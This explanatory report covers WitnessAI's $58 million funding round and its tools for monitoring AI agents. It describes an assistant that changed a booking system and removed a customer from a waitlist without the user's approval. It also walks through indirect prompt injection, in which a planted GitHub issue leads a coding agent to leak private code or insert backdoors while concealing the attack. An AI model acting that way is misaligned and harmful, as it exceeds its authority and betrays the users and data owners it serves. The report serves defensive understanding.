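# WitnessAI's $58 million funding round and its tools for securing AI agents

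## What was announced, and why AI agents are a security problem

WitnessAI, a company in Mountain View, California, sells software for monitoring and filtering other companies' use of AI. On 13 January 2026 it announced $58 million in funding, led by the venture capital firm Sound Ventures, and released a product called Agentic Security. According to the press release (WitnessAI, 2026), the product monitors which AI agents are active, which outside tools they use and what data they share, and it blocks attacks and malicious prompts before they reach an agent.

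A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one small piece (a token) at a time. A chatbot only shows that continuation to a person. If the person wants a meeting moved or a file changed, the model can only list the steps for the person to carry out, or, as *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) puts it, "you become its hands". An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks by using software tools, often in many steps without a person approving each one. The tools are ordinary functions, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and gives its input values, and other software then runs the function.

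Developers once had to write separate code for every connection between an AI application and a tool. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data. By July 2026, the project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

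### One session of a coding agent

Suppose a company keeps its code on GitHub, a code-hosting service, in one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can read the public repository and post bug reports there, which GitHub calls issues. A developer at the company asks a coding assistant to fix the bug in issue 214.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the programs involved into three kinds. The host is the assistant, which holds the conversation and exchanges text with the model. The clients run inside the host, and each handles the connection to one server. An MCP server offers tools or data to agents, and it can run on the developer's laptop or on a remote machine that belongs to somebody else. In this session, a remote server works with GitHub, and a local one reads files and runs tests.

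The clients first send each server a request, called tools/list, for a list of the tools it offers. Under the current specification, dated 28 July 2026 and covered in detail in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns each tool's name, a formal statement of its inputs and a description in ordinary language. The host then sends the model one long text containing the developer's request, the tool list and any code the assistant has already loaded.

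The model cannot fetch issue 214 itself, so it returns a tool call for the issue-reading tool with the number 214. The host passes this to the right client, which sends the server a tools/call request with the tool's name and the issue number. The server fetches the issue from GitHub, using access the developer has granted, and returns it as a block of plain text. The host adds that text to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.

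The cycle then repeats as the model issues calls to read the source file, make an edit, run a test, and finally open a pull request, which is GitHub's term for a proposed change to a repository. The session ends when the model returns ordinary text with no call, perhaps a note that the bug is fixed, which may be all the developer has read.

Whether a person has to approve any of these steps depends on the application. The maintainers of MCP describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on the conversation alone. They add that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an application that never asks for approval still conforms. In the previous revision of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), the maintainers warned that tools "represent arbitrary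 code execution", meaning that a server can run whatever its author wrote into it.

### Where the session can go wrong

*Introducing WitnessAI Agentic Security*, which WitnessAI's chief product officer published on the day of the announcement, lists prompt injection, data exfiltration and unauthorized actions as dangers of AI agents (Graves, 2026). All of them can happen while someone is fixing a software issue.

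Even without an attack, data leaves the company with the first message unless the company runs its own model. The text goes to the model provider's computers, and by the end of the session it contains source code, test output and perhaps a password left in a configuration file. The MCP servers receive less, because the standard keeps the full conversation with the host. But the values in a tool call are also data, and whoever owns a remote server receives them. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They warned that tools may operate outside the boundary that an organization monitors, and that a malfunctioning tool could leak data without anyone noticing.

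The next problem is permissions, because an agent can do whatever the developer's access allows. Graves writes that agents "use every granted permission of their human or machine identity" and lack the judgment that holds a person back, although an agent calls only the tools that the model selects. This developer can open the private repositories, so the agent can too, even though the bug concerns only the public one. A colleague fixing the bug would have no reason to look in the private repositories, and would probably wonder why if asked to. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. When a user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its high privileges to do something for a person who could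 not have done it directly.

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to misuse it. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report about an AI assistant that a customer had used to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither action, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

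The third danger is in issue 214 itself. Since anyone can post an issue, an attacker can write one that describes a plausible bug and adds a request to look something up in the company's private repositories. The server returns the whole issue as a tool result, which joins the same conversation as the developer's instruction. Researchers have demonstrated this attack against GitHub's MCP server. In the version that *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes, the agent read a planted issue, retrieved information from private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public repository.

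Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result rather than from the user. WitnessAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server security* points out that a server's descriptions of its tools go straight into the text the model reads, so an attacker who runs a server can also plant instructions there before the developer's task starts.

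Prompt injection is hard to fix because language models don't separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an old attack on databases. In that attack, someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can't mistake one for the other. A language model receives the developer's request, the tool list and the attacker's issue as one run of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole. Training can make a model more likely to favor the developer's instruction but can't guarantee that it will, and David C thinks it quite possible that no complete fix will ever exist.

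The attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker and the target. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one kind of scenario, attackers steered a coding agent assigned to fix a bug into inserting a backdoor. Nearly all the scenarios also required that the agent's final message give no sign of the attack, so a developer reading only that message would have suspected nothing.

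Those participants had an easier task than a real attacker would. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models are also now a year old. Still, a rate of half a percent is worrying when an attacker can post as many issues as he likes.

Attacks found in the wild look weaker. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real injection attempts from GitHub and replayed them against five models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model called gpt-5.6-luna, carried out eight. Its failures matter because companies tend to choose small, fast models for agents that process every new issue. The other four models' good record is also partly due to missing answers, since Claude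 Opus returned nothing in 22 of the 43 runs.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the software around the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested an attack that hid instructions in a project's test file before a user asked a coding agent to run the tests. With the same model, GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded about half the time in OpenAI's Codex and about 12% of the time in OpenCode, another coding agent. A company therefore can't fully judge its exposure from the model its developers use.

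If the developer had pasted issue 214 into a chatbot with no tools, the planted text might have fooled the model just as easily, but the result would have been a wrong diagnosis or a bad line of code on a screen, which the developer would still have to copy into the project. When an agent's model is fooled, it outputs a tool call, and a server carries it out with real access, possibly before anyone has read it. According to David C, the damage is limited to the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The difference between chatbots and agents isn't absolute, since people do act on bad advice from chatbots. An application that asks for confirmation before every call makes its agent safer by making it more like a chatbot, but it also loses some of the speed that people wanted an agent for.

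### The case against older security tools

Companies already own a lot of security software, and WitnessAI has to persuade them that it is not enough. Its chief executive, Rick Caccia, argued in the press release that the alternative to WitnessAI is to stitch together network proxies, firewalls, data-loss filters and monitoring programs on each machine, which he called "a complex mess". Graves makes the technical argument that agents bring risks that traditional tools "were not built to detect", and that keyword filters miss what a prompt is meant to achieve. This is a vendor's case for its own product. SiliconANGLE's *After raising $59M, WitnessAI debuts Agentic Security* (2026) repeated it the same day, attributing it to WitnessAI without testing it.

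The session supports part of the argument. A simple firewall allows or blocks connections by address, and the bug fix and the theft use the same connections to the model provider and GitHub, whose addresses the company approved long ago. A data-loss filter searches outgoing traffic for patterns such as a card number or the word "confidential". It might catch a password in a familiar format, but it is much less likely to catch private code that the model has summarized in its own words. Antivirus software wouldn't recognize the planted issue as an attack, since it consists of a few English sentences.

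One part of the argument has weakened since January. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires requests to remote servers to name the tool in an HTTP header, which network equipment can read without opening the body of the request. The maintainers made the change partly so that ordinary gateways could allow or block calls by tool name. A company could now let agents read issues but block their pull requests, using equipment it may already have, if that equipment can decrypt the traffic. But the tool's name doesn't show whether a particular pull request contains stolen code, and messages between a local server and the host on the same laptop don't pass through a firewall on the company's network.

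Independent authorities support much of WitnessAI's account of the problem. David C advises against relying on filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. The six agencies describe gaps in the security tools available for agents, and note that controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents. In a Federal Register (2026) notice of 8 January, five days before the announcement, US officials asked industry how it secures AI agents and reported that government researchers had already demonstrated the hijacking of agents.

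The six agencies disagree with the vendors about the remedy. They want organizations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, and they emphasize the long-standing principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. In the example session, an agent with access only to the public repository could not retrieve private code through the GitHub server, even if it followed the instructions in the planted issue, and no software would have to judge anyone's intent. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which is much more cautious than anything in WitnessAI's material.

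David C also writes that products can reduce the risk of prompt injection, but that customers should beware of any that claim to "stop" it. Five weeks later, WitnessAI said in its press release that its policies "stop novel threats like prompt injection".

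## The funding round: who invested, on what terms, and what was not disclosed

Ballistic Ventures, a venture capital firm that specializes in cybersecurity, incubated WitnessAI in 2023, setting up the business and supporting it before it had a product to sell. According to SiliconANGLE's *WitnessAI unveils AI safety platform after securing $27.5M in venture capital* (2024), Ballistic chose the founders itself, because it expected companies to need help governing their use of AI. Rick Caccia, the chief executive, had previously held product and marketing jobs at Palo Alto Networks, Google and Symantec.

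On 21 May 2024, WitnessAI (2024) announced a $27.5 million Series A, the usual name for a startup's first large round of venture capital. Ballistic and GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, led the round jointly. WitnessAI then had more than 20 "design partners", companies that try out an unfinished product and comment on it, and it planned to start a beta test with early deployments from June. The product went on general sale on 22 October 2024, before WitnessAI added tools for AI agents. WitnessAI (2024) said companies could use it to watch what employees typed into outside services such as ChatGPT and to protect their own customer-service chatbots.

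The two rounds total $85.5 million, which is consistent with the "over $85 million" in Arghire's *WitnessAI Raises $58 Million for AI Security Platform*, published in the trade publication SecurityWeek. (SiliconANGLE's headline gives $59 million for the second round, which looks like a slip, since the article itself gives $58 million.) *WitnessAI*, a profile by the business data company Crustdata, gives the same total but counts three rounds and describes only two. The third may be a startup program run by Amazon's cloud business and the security company CrowdStrike, which the profile lists among the backers without an amount. Nobody has published what Ballistic spent on the company before the Series A.

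### The investors and their reasons

The January press release lists five funds. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, led the round. Kutcher said that doubt holds companies back from AI more than outdated technology does, and that WitnessAI had shown it could give them confidence. Sound Ventures was also an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would benefit from a product that might reassure companies enough to use more AI.

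Qualcomm Ventures and Samsung Ventures invested with on-device AI in mind. Tushar Gupta of Qualcomm Ventures expects AI to run partly in data centers and partly on phones and other devices. A Samsung Ventures vice president, whom the press release does not name, said that as models move onto devices, companies will need controls that protect those devices as well as desktops and servers.

This forecast points to a problem for WitnessAI. In 2024 the company described a platform that intercepts traffic between users and language models without installing anything on the user's device. That platform could not intercept prompts to a model that runs entirely on a phone, because they never cross the network. To control such a model, WitnessAI would need software on the phone or help from the companies that make the phone and its chips. That would be a good reason to want Samsung and Qualcomm as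 shareholders, but neither announced any technical project with WitnessAI.

Fin Capital, which invests in financial technology, invested through a fund it runs with the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC). The bank announced the $300 million SMBC Fin Atlas Beyond Fund in July 2025 to invest in American startups (SMBC, 2025). According to the Japanese version of the notice, the bank also wanted to build contacts with startups and universities that would help change how it works (SMBC, 2025). The fund's investment committee has two members from the bank and two from Fin Capital, according to Banking Dive.

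Fin Capital's managing partner, Logan Allin, said WitnessAI could lead the market for securing AI at banks, asset managers and insurers. Keiji Matsunaga, a general manager in SMBC's digital strategy department, said supporting WitnessAI's growth was very important to the bank. Matsunaga did not say whether SMBC uses the product.

Forgepoint Capital Partners, a cybersecurity investor, gave no reason for investing in the press release. In *WitnessAI Raises $58M to Help Enterprises Move Faster With AI*, Caccia (2026) added a sixth investor, Silver Buckshot Ventures, which he counted among the "angels", usually people who invest their own money in young companies. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity journalist and author, founded Silver Buckshot. In Axios' *WitnessAI nabs $58M to secure enterprise AI*, she warned of data loss and manipulation on an unprecedented scale if companies cannot use AI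 and agents safely.

It is unclear whether Ballistic and GV invested again. Caccia wrote that the new investors "join" them, which would be true either way. Crustdata lists GV as a participant in the January round. *Foley Represents Samsung Ventures as Investor in $58M Funding Round for WitnessAI*, published by Samsung Ventures' law firm, Foley & Lardner, does not list GV, but it names only the main investors. Existing shareholders know a startup's accounts better than newcomers do, so other investors often treat whether they invest again as a hint about how the business is doing.

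### What "strategic" means

WitnessAI called the $58 million "strategic funding" and did not give the round a letter, although a Series B would normally follow a Series A. "Strategic" has no legal meaning here, but it usually indicates that some of the money comes from companies with a business interest in the startup.

An ordinary venture capital firm raises money from outside backers such as pension funds, buys shares in startups, and has to sell them at a profit within several years. A corporate, or strategic, investor also wants a profit, but its parent company often wants something more, such as an early look at a technology or a product that makes the parent's own products easier to sell. By this definition, Samsung Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and the SMBC fund are strategic investors, while Sound Ventures and Forgepoint are ordinary ones. An ordinary venture firm therefore led what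 WitnessAI called a strategic round. Part of the Series A also came from a corporate parent, since GV invests Alphabet's money.

A corporate investor can help a startup find customers. Entrepreneur's *This Japanese Bank's Venture Push Deepens India Bet* makes this point about a separate SMBC fund in Asia, whose startups get a backer that already has banks and customer networks in the countries they want to enter. If SMBC adopted WitnessAI's software, other Japanese banks could ask a respected bank about it. Samsung could offer the software on the phones it sells to companies.

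The same ties can put off the investor's competitors. Allin wants WitnessAI to sell to banks of all sizes, many of which compete with SMBC. They might hesitate to let a company that SMBC partly owns inspect what their employees type into AI tools. A shareholding doesn't give SMBC access to those prompts, and WitnessAI says it runs a separate copy of its platform for each customer, encrypted with the customer's own keys. But investors often receive regular financial reports, which can reveal who a startup's largest customers are. Some corporate investors also negotiate a right to hear about, or match, any offer to buy the startup, which can discourage other buyers. It is not public whether Samsung, Qualcomm or SMBC has any such right.

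Ordinary investors can have conflicts as well. Three months after the WitnessAI round, *Capsule Security* (Henault, Park and Shih, 2026) announced that Forgepoint was co-leading a $7 million investment in Capsule, another startup that secures AI agents. It described Capsule's founders as building "the definitive security layer for the agentic enterprise", while WitnessAI describes itself as "the confidence layer for enterprise AI". Forgepoint now has a stake in both companies, which may well compete for the same customers.

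The new investors have no visible role on WitnessAI's board. The company's undated profile, *AI Is Changing Everything. We're Making Sure It's Safe*, lists four directors: Barmak Meftah and Roger Thornton, partners at Ballistic; Karim Faris, a partner at GV; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who directed the US National Security Agency and led the military's Cyber Command. Lead investors often take a board seat, so either Sound Ventures did not take one or the page is out of date. If the list is correct, Ballistic, which created WitnessAI, still holds half the seats.

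Nakasone is also a director of OpenAI. Monitoring employees' use of ChatGPT was one of WitnessAI's first selling points, and OpenAI is now moving into security itself. It has agreed to buy a company that tests AI agents for weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Nakasone told Axios that attackers who want a company's most sensitive information will go after its agents. He knows the subject well, but he was also speaking as a director of WitnessAI, which sells protection against such attacks.

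### The missing valuation

WitnessAI disclosed the size of the round, the main investors and, in general terms, how it would use the money. It did not disclose its valuation, its revenue, how much each fund paid, or what rights came with the shares.

The valuation determines how much of the company the investors received. Investors usually quote it "post-money", meaning it includes the cash they have just put in. The $58 million would have bought about 19% of WitnessAI at a post-money valuation of $300 million, but just under 10% at $600 million, leaving more for the founders, employees and earlier investors.

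A valuation also shows how much growth the investors were paying for, but only when compared with revenue. Software investors often divide a company's value by its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Value after the round | Share sold for $58 million | Value divided by ARR of $6 million | Value divided by ARR of $60 million |
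|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 19.3% | 50 | 5 |
| $600 million | 9.7% | 100 | 10 |

The public facts about WitnessAI are consistent with a valuation of either 5 or 100 times annual recurring revenue (ARR). At 5 times, investors would be paying a modest price for an already large business, while at 100 times, nearly all of the price would be a bet on future sales.

Promptfoo, a smaller company in the field, was reportedly worth $86 million after raising $18.4 million in July 2025, so its new investors received about 21% of the company. If WitnessAI's investors received the same share for their $58 million, WitnessAI was worth about $270 million after the round. This estimate is rough because the share sold varies a lot between rounds, and a startup can sell a smaller share for the same money when more investors are competing to get in.

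A regulatory filing would supply only some of the missing details. American companies that sell shares privately usually notify the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form D, which lists the amount raised, the number of investors, and the names of directors and executives. It also includes a revenue range, unless the company declines to give one. It doesn't include a valuation or each investor's share. Axios, SiliconANGLE and SecurityWeek cite no such filing in their reports on the round, and none of them gives a valuation.

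### Growth, staff and customers

WitnessAI's main evidence of success is that its annual recurring revenue (ARR) grew by more than 500% in the 12 months before the announcement. Taken literally, growth of 500% means ARR became six times as large, which could be a rise from $1 million to $6 million or from $10 million to $60 million.

Revenue probably started from a low base, since the 12 months began around January 2025, less than three months after the product went on sale. Caccia said in October 2024 that customers had been signing prepaid multiyear contracts before the final version shipped, so WitnessAI did have some income when the period began. But sixfold growth is much easier in a product's first full year than in its third. In August 2025, WitnessAI (2025) mentioned a quarter of record sales, but the product had been on sale for ten months, so any quarter of decent growth would have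 set a record.

In October 2025, Fortune magazine and the venture firm Lightspeed put WitnessAI on their Cyber 60, a list of fast-growing private security companies. WitnessAI (2025) publicized the listing without giving a revenue figure.

According to the press release, headcount also grew fivefold in the 12 months before the announcement, but estimates from Crustdata, which has tracked the company weekly since May 2023, suggest much slower growth. Crustdata estimates that the company had 44 employees in December 2024 and 101 in August 2026. Its growth rates imply about 103 in February 2026, just after the announcement. On these figures, headcount grew to about 2.3 times its December 2024 level in 14 months. Fivefold growth would have brought it to 220.

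Crustdata's numbers are estimates and may leave out some employees, but they would have to leave out more than half to close the gap. A longer period would explain the gap better, since the same data imply that staff grew from about 24 in August 2024 to 103, a little over fourfold. In his own post, Caccia applied the 12-month limit to the revenue figure and then mentioned the fivefold growth in staff, so the press release may have merged two different periods.

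WitnessAI said in January that its customers included some of the largest listed companies in financial services, utilities, car making, airlines, retail and telecommunications, but it named none of them. Security companies often keep customers anonymous, partly because attackers could use a list of which company runs which defenses. But without names, outsiders can't ask customers how well the product works.

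The AI Conference's *WitnessAI*, an undated startup competition entry, describes deployments at a global airline, a telecom company, a payments processor and a credit union. The credit union may be VyStar, in Florida, whose chief information security officer, Carl Scaffidi, praised the product as a beta tester in October 2024.

WitnessAI's April 2026 case study, *Top 5 Global Telecom Deploys AI Security to 150,000+ Employees*, describes the largest deployment for which any detail is available. The telecom company's security staff had refused to allow AI tools until they could see how employees used them. WitnessAI connected its software to the company's existing network equipment in under 10 days, across three subsidiaries with separate security systems. The case study reports that the business then approved AI for all employees. It gives no figures on attacks blocked, data leaks prevented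 or false alarms, so it is evidence of fast installation, but not of how well the filtering works.

In January, WitnessAI said it was protecting "hundreds of thousands" of employees and applications. If the telecom deployment was already running, that one customer could have accounted for half of the total or more.

### What has happened since January

WitnessAI said it would spend the money on its product and on "global go-to-market", which means sales, marketing and partners in more countries. It did not say how much would go to each. Caccia told Axios that he was looking at expanding internationally, possibly through internet providers and companies that manage security for others.

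The clearest result came on 14 April 2026, when WitnessAI (2026) announced that NTT DATA Japan, a large technology services company, would resell its platform to Japanese businesses. NTT DATA Japan and other NTT DATA companies in the country had already installed the software for their own use, and NTT DATA Japan built the technology into a consulting service called "Responsible and Secure AI". Its endorsement carries some weight because it has used the product, though it now also earns money from selling it.

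SMBC, a Japanese bank, invested in WitnessAI in January, and NTT DATA Japan signed up as a reseller in April. Neither announcement says that SMBC introduced the two companies. They may well have been working together before the funding round, since NTT DATA Japan had finished its own installation before the April announcement. There is no public sign that Samsung or Qualcomm sells WitnessAI's software or builds it into a device.

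In June 2026, WitnessAI released Agentic Control, which can block agents' tool calls. Its workforce has not visibly grown. Crustdata estimates that it had 101 employees in August, slightly fewer than in February, and its profile of the company shows one open job, in sales. WitnessAI may be relying on resellers to sell abroad, which would require fewer new staff, or it may have done most of its hiring before the money arrived.

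There is little evidence of another round. Signalbase's *WitnessAI Secures $35.0M*, an entry in an automated funding tracker, names no investors. The same page lists a $19.7 billion funding round for Nuance Healthcare, a figure that matches what Microsoft agreed to pay for all of Nuance in 2021, so the tracker's entries need checking. Crustdata's August profile still lists January's $58 million as the latest funding.

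WitnessAI may not have needed more money yet. Assuming each employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a staff of 100 costs $30 million a year. The January round alone would then cover almost two years of staff costs, before counting computing costs or income from customers.

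## How the software finds agents by reading network traffic

WitnessAI finds AI agents mainly by reading the messages that pass between a company's computers and outside AI services. When the developer in the earlier example asks the coding assistant to fix issue 214, the assistant sends a request to the company that runs the model. Encryption normally hides the contents of that request from everyone in between, so the employer can see that the laptop has contacted a model provider, but not the source code in the message or the list of tools the assistant offers the model.

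### From the laptop to the model provider

Many large companies already send their employees' web traffic through a security gateway, a service that checks it before it goes out to the internet. WitnessAI connects its proxy to that gateway. WitnessAI's *Netskope SWG* describes how this works with a gateway from the security company Netskope. A Netskope program on an employee's laptop sends a request to the gateway, which checks whether the destination is on a list of AI services. If it is, the gateway decrypts the request, adds the employee's user name and forwards it to a WitnessAI proxy that serves only that customer. The proxy applies the customer's rules and passes the request to the model provider. WitnessAI logs both the prompt and the model's response.

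The gateway forwards only traffic that matches the list of AI services, which WitnessAI maintains. Prisma Access, a gateway from Palo Alto Networks, can check for a new version of the list every five minutes, according to WitnessAI's *Prisma Access*. Customers of a third gateway company, Zscaler, give WitnessAI an administrator account that it uses to edit the list directly. WitnessAI covers more than 4,000 AI applications, but requests to a service not yet on the list do not reach the proxy.

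Decryption depends on a certificate. When a laptop opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site presents a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The laptop accepts the certificate only if it was signed by an organization the laptop trusts, known as a certificate authority. An inspecting proxy presents its own certificate in the website's name. No public authority would sign that certificate, so the proxy signs it with a private authority that the company's administrators have already configured the laptop to trust. The laptop then encrypts its message to the proxy, which decrypts it, reads it and opens a second encrypted connection to the real website. The open-source program mitmproxy works the same way, and its *About Certificates* notes that it can decrypt traffic only if the client trusts its authority.

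In the gateway arrangement, the laptop trusts the gateway and the gateway trusts WitnessAI, so both can read the developer's request. Anyone who stole a trusted authority's private key could impersonate websites to every machine that trusts it. That may be why WitnessAI's *Zscaler Beta* advises customers who want to supply their own certificate to create a separate one for WitnessAI. An engineer writing for CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, built a similar proxy for an AI agent and warned that the proxy itself also needs to be secured and monitored.

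Inspecting traffic can also stop software from working properly. Some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and ignore the laptop's. Akamai's *Distribute the SIA Proxy certificate*, written for a proxy other than WitnessAI's, shows a Python program that could not connect until an administrator added the proxy's certificate to Python's own list. Engineers write many custom agents in Python, so they may have to do this for each one. In February 2026, WitnessAI (2026) listed a problem that kept people behind a Zscaler gateway from creating blank documents in the web version of Microsoft Office. In March, according to a stored copy of its release notes, WitnessAI (2026) fixed a fault that had kept dictation from working properly in Word and Copilot.

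The customer also has to decide what happens when the proxy is unreachable. By default, WitnessAI lets AI traffic from remote laptops go straight to its destination with no controls, although customers can ask for a different setting. This lets people keep working during an outage, but their AI traffic isn't logged.

### Remote laptops and the "no agents" claim

An employee's laptop may connect to the internet from home without going through the company's gateway. For these laptops WitnessAI sells Witness Anywhere, which changes the laptop's own settings. As WitnessAI's *Deploying on Windows with CrowdStrike* explains, administrators run a script that installs a proxy auto-configuration file, which programs consult to decide where to send each request. The file's rules direct AI traffic to the customer's WitnessAI proxy. According to WitnessAI's *Witness Anywhere*, this works only on devices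 that the employer manages, which excludes employees' own laptops, and each device must belong to a user whom WitnessAI already has on record.

Some desktop applications do not follow the rules properly, so the script can also install Stunnel, an open-source program that runs on the laptop and sends their traffic to WitnessAI through an encrypted tunnel. According to WitnessAI's *Witness Anywhere with Stunnel*, the company compiles and signs its own version, which starts automatically and runs in the background.

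WitnessAI nevertheless wrote on the front page of its documentation in December 2025 that "No agents are installed on user devices", and a stored copy from March 2026 has the same sentence. (An agent here is a program that stays on a device to monitor or manage it, not an AI agent.) A stored copy of WitnessAI's *Witness Anywhere Overview* says that the company's scripts "are not persistent agents". That is true of the scripts, which run and finish, but Stunnel stays on the device. Administrators can find it in the device's list of installed software, according to a stored copy of WitnessAI's *Maintenance & Support*. In release notes for 17 March 2026, also a stored copy, WitnessAI (2026) reported fixing a fault in "the WitnessAI device agent" that had broken connections on some Windows machines.

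The claim is fair for an office laptop behind a gateway, though the gateway's maker may have its own program on the laptop, as Netskope does. It is misleading for many remote laptops. The marketing goes further than the documentation. WitnessAI's *Observe All AI Usage* promises complete coverage of Microsoft's Copilot application for Windows "without deploying endpoint clients or browser extensions", but on remote Windows laptops, WitnessAI installs Stunnel specifically for the personal version of Copilot.

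### Telling an agent from a chatbot

Once the proxy has a readable request, WitnessAI looks for what Graves calls "tool advertisements", the lists of tools that a coding assistant sends to the model. A plain chat session doesn't need these lists. WitnessAI (2026) said in June that a session counts as agentic if the client advertises tools or calls an external MCP server. A security team could then allow ChatGPT for research while watching sessions that connect to tools nobody has checked.

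This test identifies what a session could do. An assistant that offers the model thirty tools but never uses one still counts as an agent, so a long list of agents doesn't necessarily mean much agent activity. The record of tool calls is a better guide to what the agents did. In the bug-fixing session, it would show the assistant reading issue 214 and then, if the planted instructions worked, reading files in a private repository.

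WitnessAI also builds a file on each MCP server that agents contact. According to a March 2026 archived copy of WitnessAI's *Agents*, the file includes the server's internet address, name, version and vendor, the tools it offers and how often agents use it. Graves adds that WitnessAI assigns each server a category, such as software development, research or data access. The console displays a diagram that connects departments to the agents they use and the servers those agents reach, with larger circles for heavier use. A security analyst might see from the diagram that the finance department's agents have started sending data to an unfamiliar server.

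Each file also contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the server's certificate. It can help distinguish the real GitHub server from an imitation with a similar name. The fingerprint changes when the owner renews the certificate, but not when the owner rewrites the tools. The list of tools is more useful for spotting a server that has become malicious, since it would include any instructions newly planted in a tool's description.

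### What WitnessAI can see of each kind of agent

WitnessAI's documentation divides agents into plug-ins to AI applications, agents inside other companies' software, and custom agents. How much of an agent's traffic the proxy can read depends on where the agent runs and whether its messages cross a network the customer controls.

Applications on an employee's computer, such as Claude, Cursor or ChatGPT with plug-ins, are the easiest to watch. They exchange messages directly with a model provider, and those messages contain the tool list, the model's tool calls and the results. WitnessAI can therefore indirectly observe even tools that run on the computer. When a coding assistant runs a test through a local MCP server, its messages to and from that server stay on the computer. But the model is in a data center, so its tool call and the test results both pass through the proxy.

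WitnessAI sees only the messages between the assistant and the model, though. If a malicious local server read a password file while running the test and left that out of its results, those messages would not reveal it. The documentation has categories for remote MCP servers and for private ones on a company's infrastructure, but none for servers on the user's machine. Graves's claim that the product finds "local agents running on developer machines" can still be true if those agents use a remote model. The proxy can't detect an agent whose model also runs on the laptop, just as it can't detect a model on a phone.

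Even when an agent's traffic passes through the proxy, WitnessAI has to write and update support for each application, because applications format their messages differently. Graves's January launch post listed VS Code, a popular code editor, among the programs in which WitnessAI finds agents. But until 17 March, the console showed only the main conversation from the Claude Code extension in VS Code and left out calls to tools connected through MCP. It also missed prompts that people typed in the online version of Excel. On 19 March, WitnessAI added support for OpenAI's Responses API, a newer way for programs to send requests to OpenAI's models, but only for customers who asked for it. Such frequent fixes are hard to reconcile with the "100%" visibility into "every AI interaction" that WitnessAI advertises, though they are normal for a product that has to keep up with other companies' software.

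Agents inside other companies' software, such as Microsoft's Copilot agents and Salesforce's Agentforce, are much harder to watch. They run on the vendor's computers and, according to the documentation, operate "with limited visibility from network inspection". Suppose a sales manager asks an agent in Salesforce to find neglected customers and email them. The proxy may see the manager's request, if traffic to that service passes through it. But the agent looks up the customers and sends the emails within Salesforce's systems, which the proxy can't inspect. An agent that starts work on a schedule, or when a customer writes in, may run without any request from an employee.

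This gap is serious because agents in business software often have access to a company's most valuable records. WitnessAI says it can also connect to applications through their programming interfaces, which might supply some of the missing information, depending on what Microsoft or Salesforce chose to share.

Custom agents, which a company's own engineers build with frameworks such as LangChain, vary the most. If an agent runs on an office computer and uses an outside model, its traffic through the proxy may resemble a coding assistant's. If it runs on servers rented from Amazon or Microsoft, its traffic doesn't pass through the office gateway, so the company would have to route it to WitnessAI deliberately. In June, WitnessAI (2026) announced that the platform automatically discovers custom agents in the public cloud, but didn't explain how. Engineers can also program an agent to send its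 prompts and responses to WitnessAI for screening, but this is little help in finding agents that nobody has told the security team about.

The CNCF engineer dealt with this by running an agent called OpenClaw on a small cluster of programs and setting the network to drop any outgoing traffic that did not go through a proxy. This gave him a record of every outside request the agent made and let him restrict the agent to two websites. The approach works well for an agent whose location is known. But as he points out, controlling where an agent connects doesn't make its decisions correct or safe.

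### When customers could use it

Graves wrote in his launch post of 13 January 2026 that Agentic Security was "available January 2026". MSSP Alert's *WitnessAI Extends Its LLM Protections to AI Agents*, a trade report from the same week, said the features would arrive that month. It also quoted Graves as saying that WitnessAI was then securing "hundreds of agent sessions" and would be securing millions a year later.

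WitnessAI (2026) introduced a way to rank alerts as high, medium or low on 13 January, and a stored copy of that day's release notes does not mention agents. In the stored March copy of its *Agents* page, WitnessAI opens with a note that the agentic features "are now available by request" and invites organizations that want "a test drive" to contact their WitnessAI administrator. In June, WitnessAI described the follow-up product, Agentic Control, as available to all customers.

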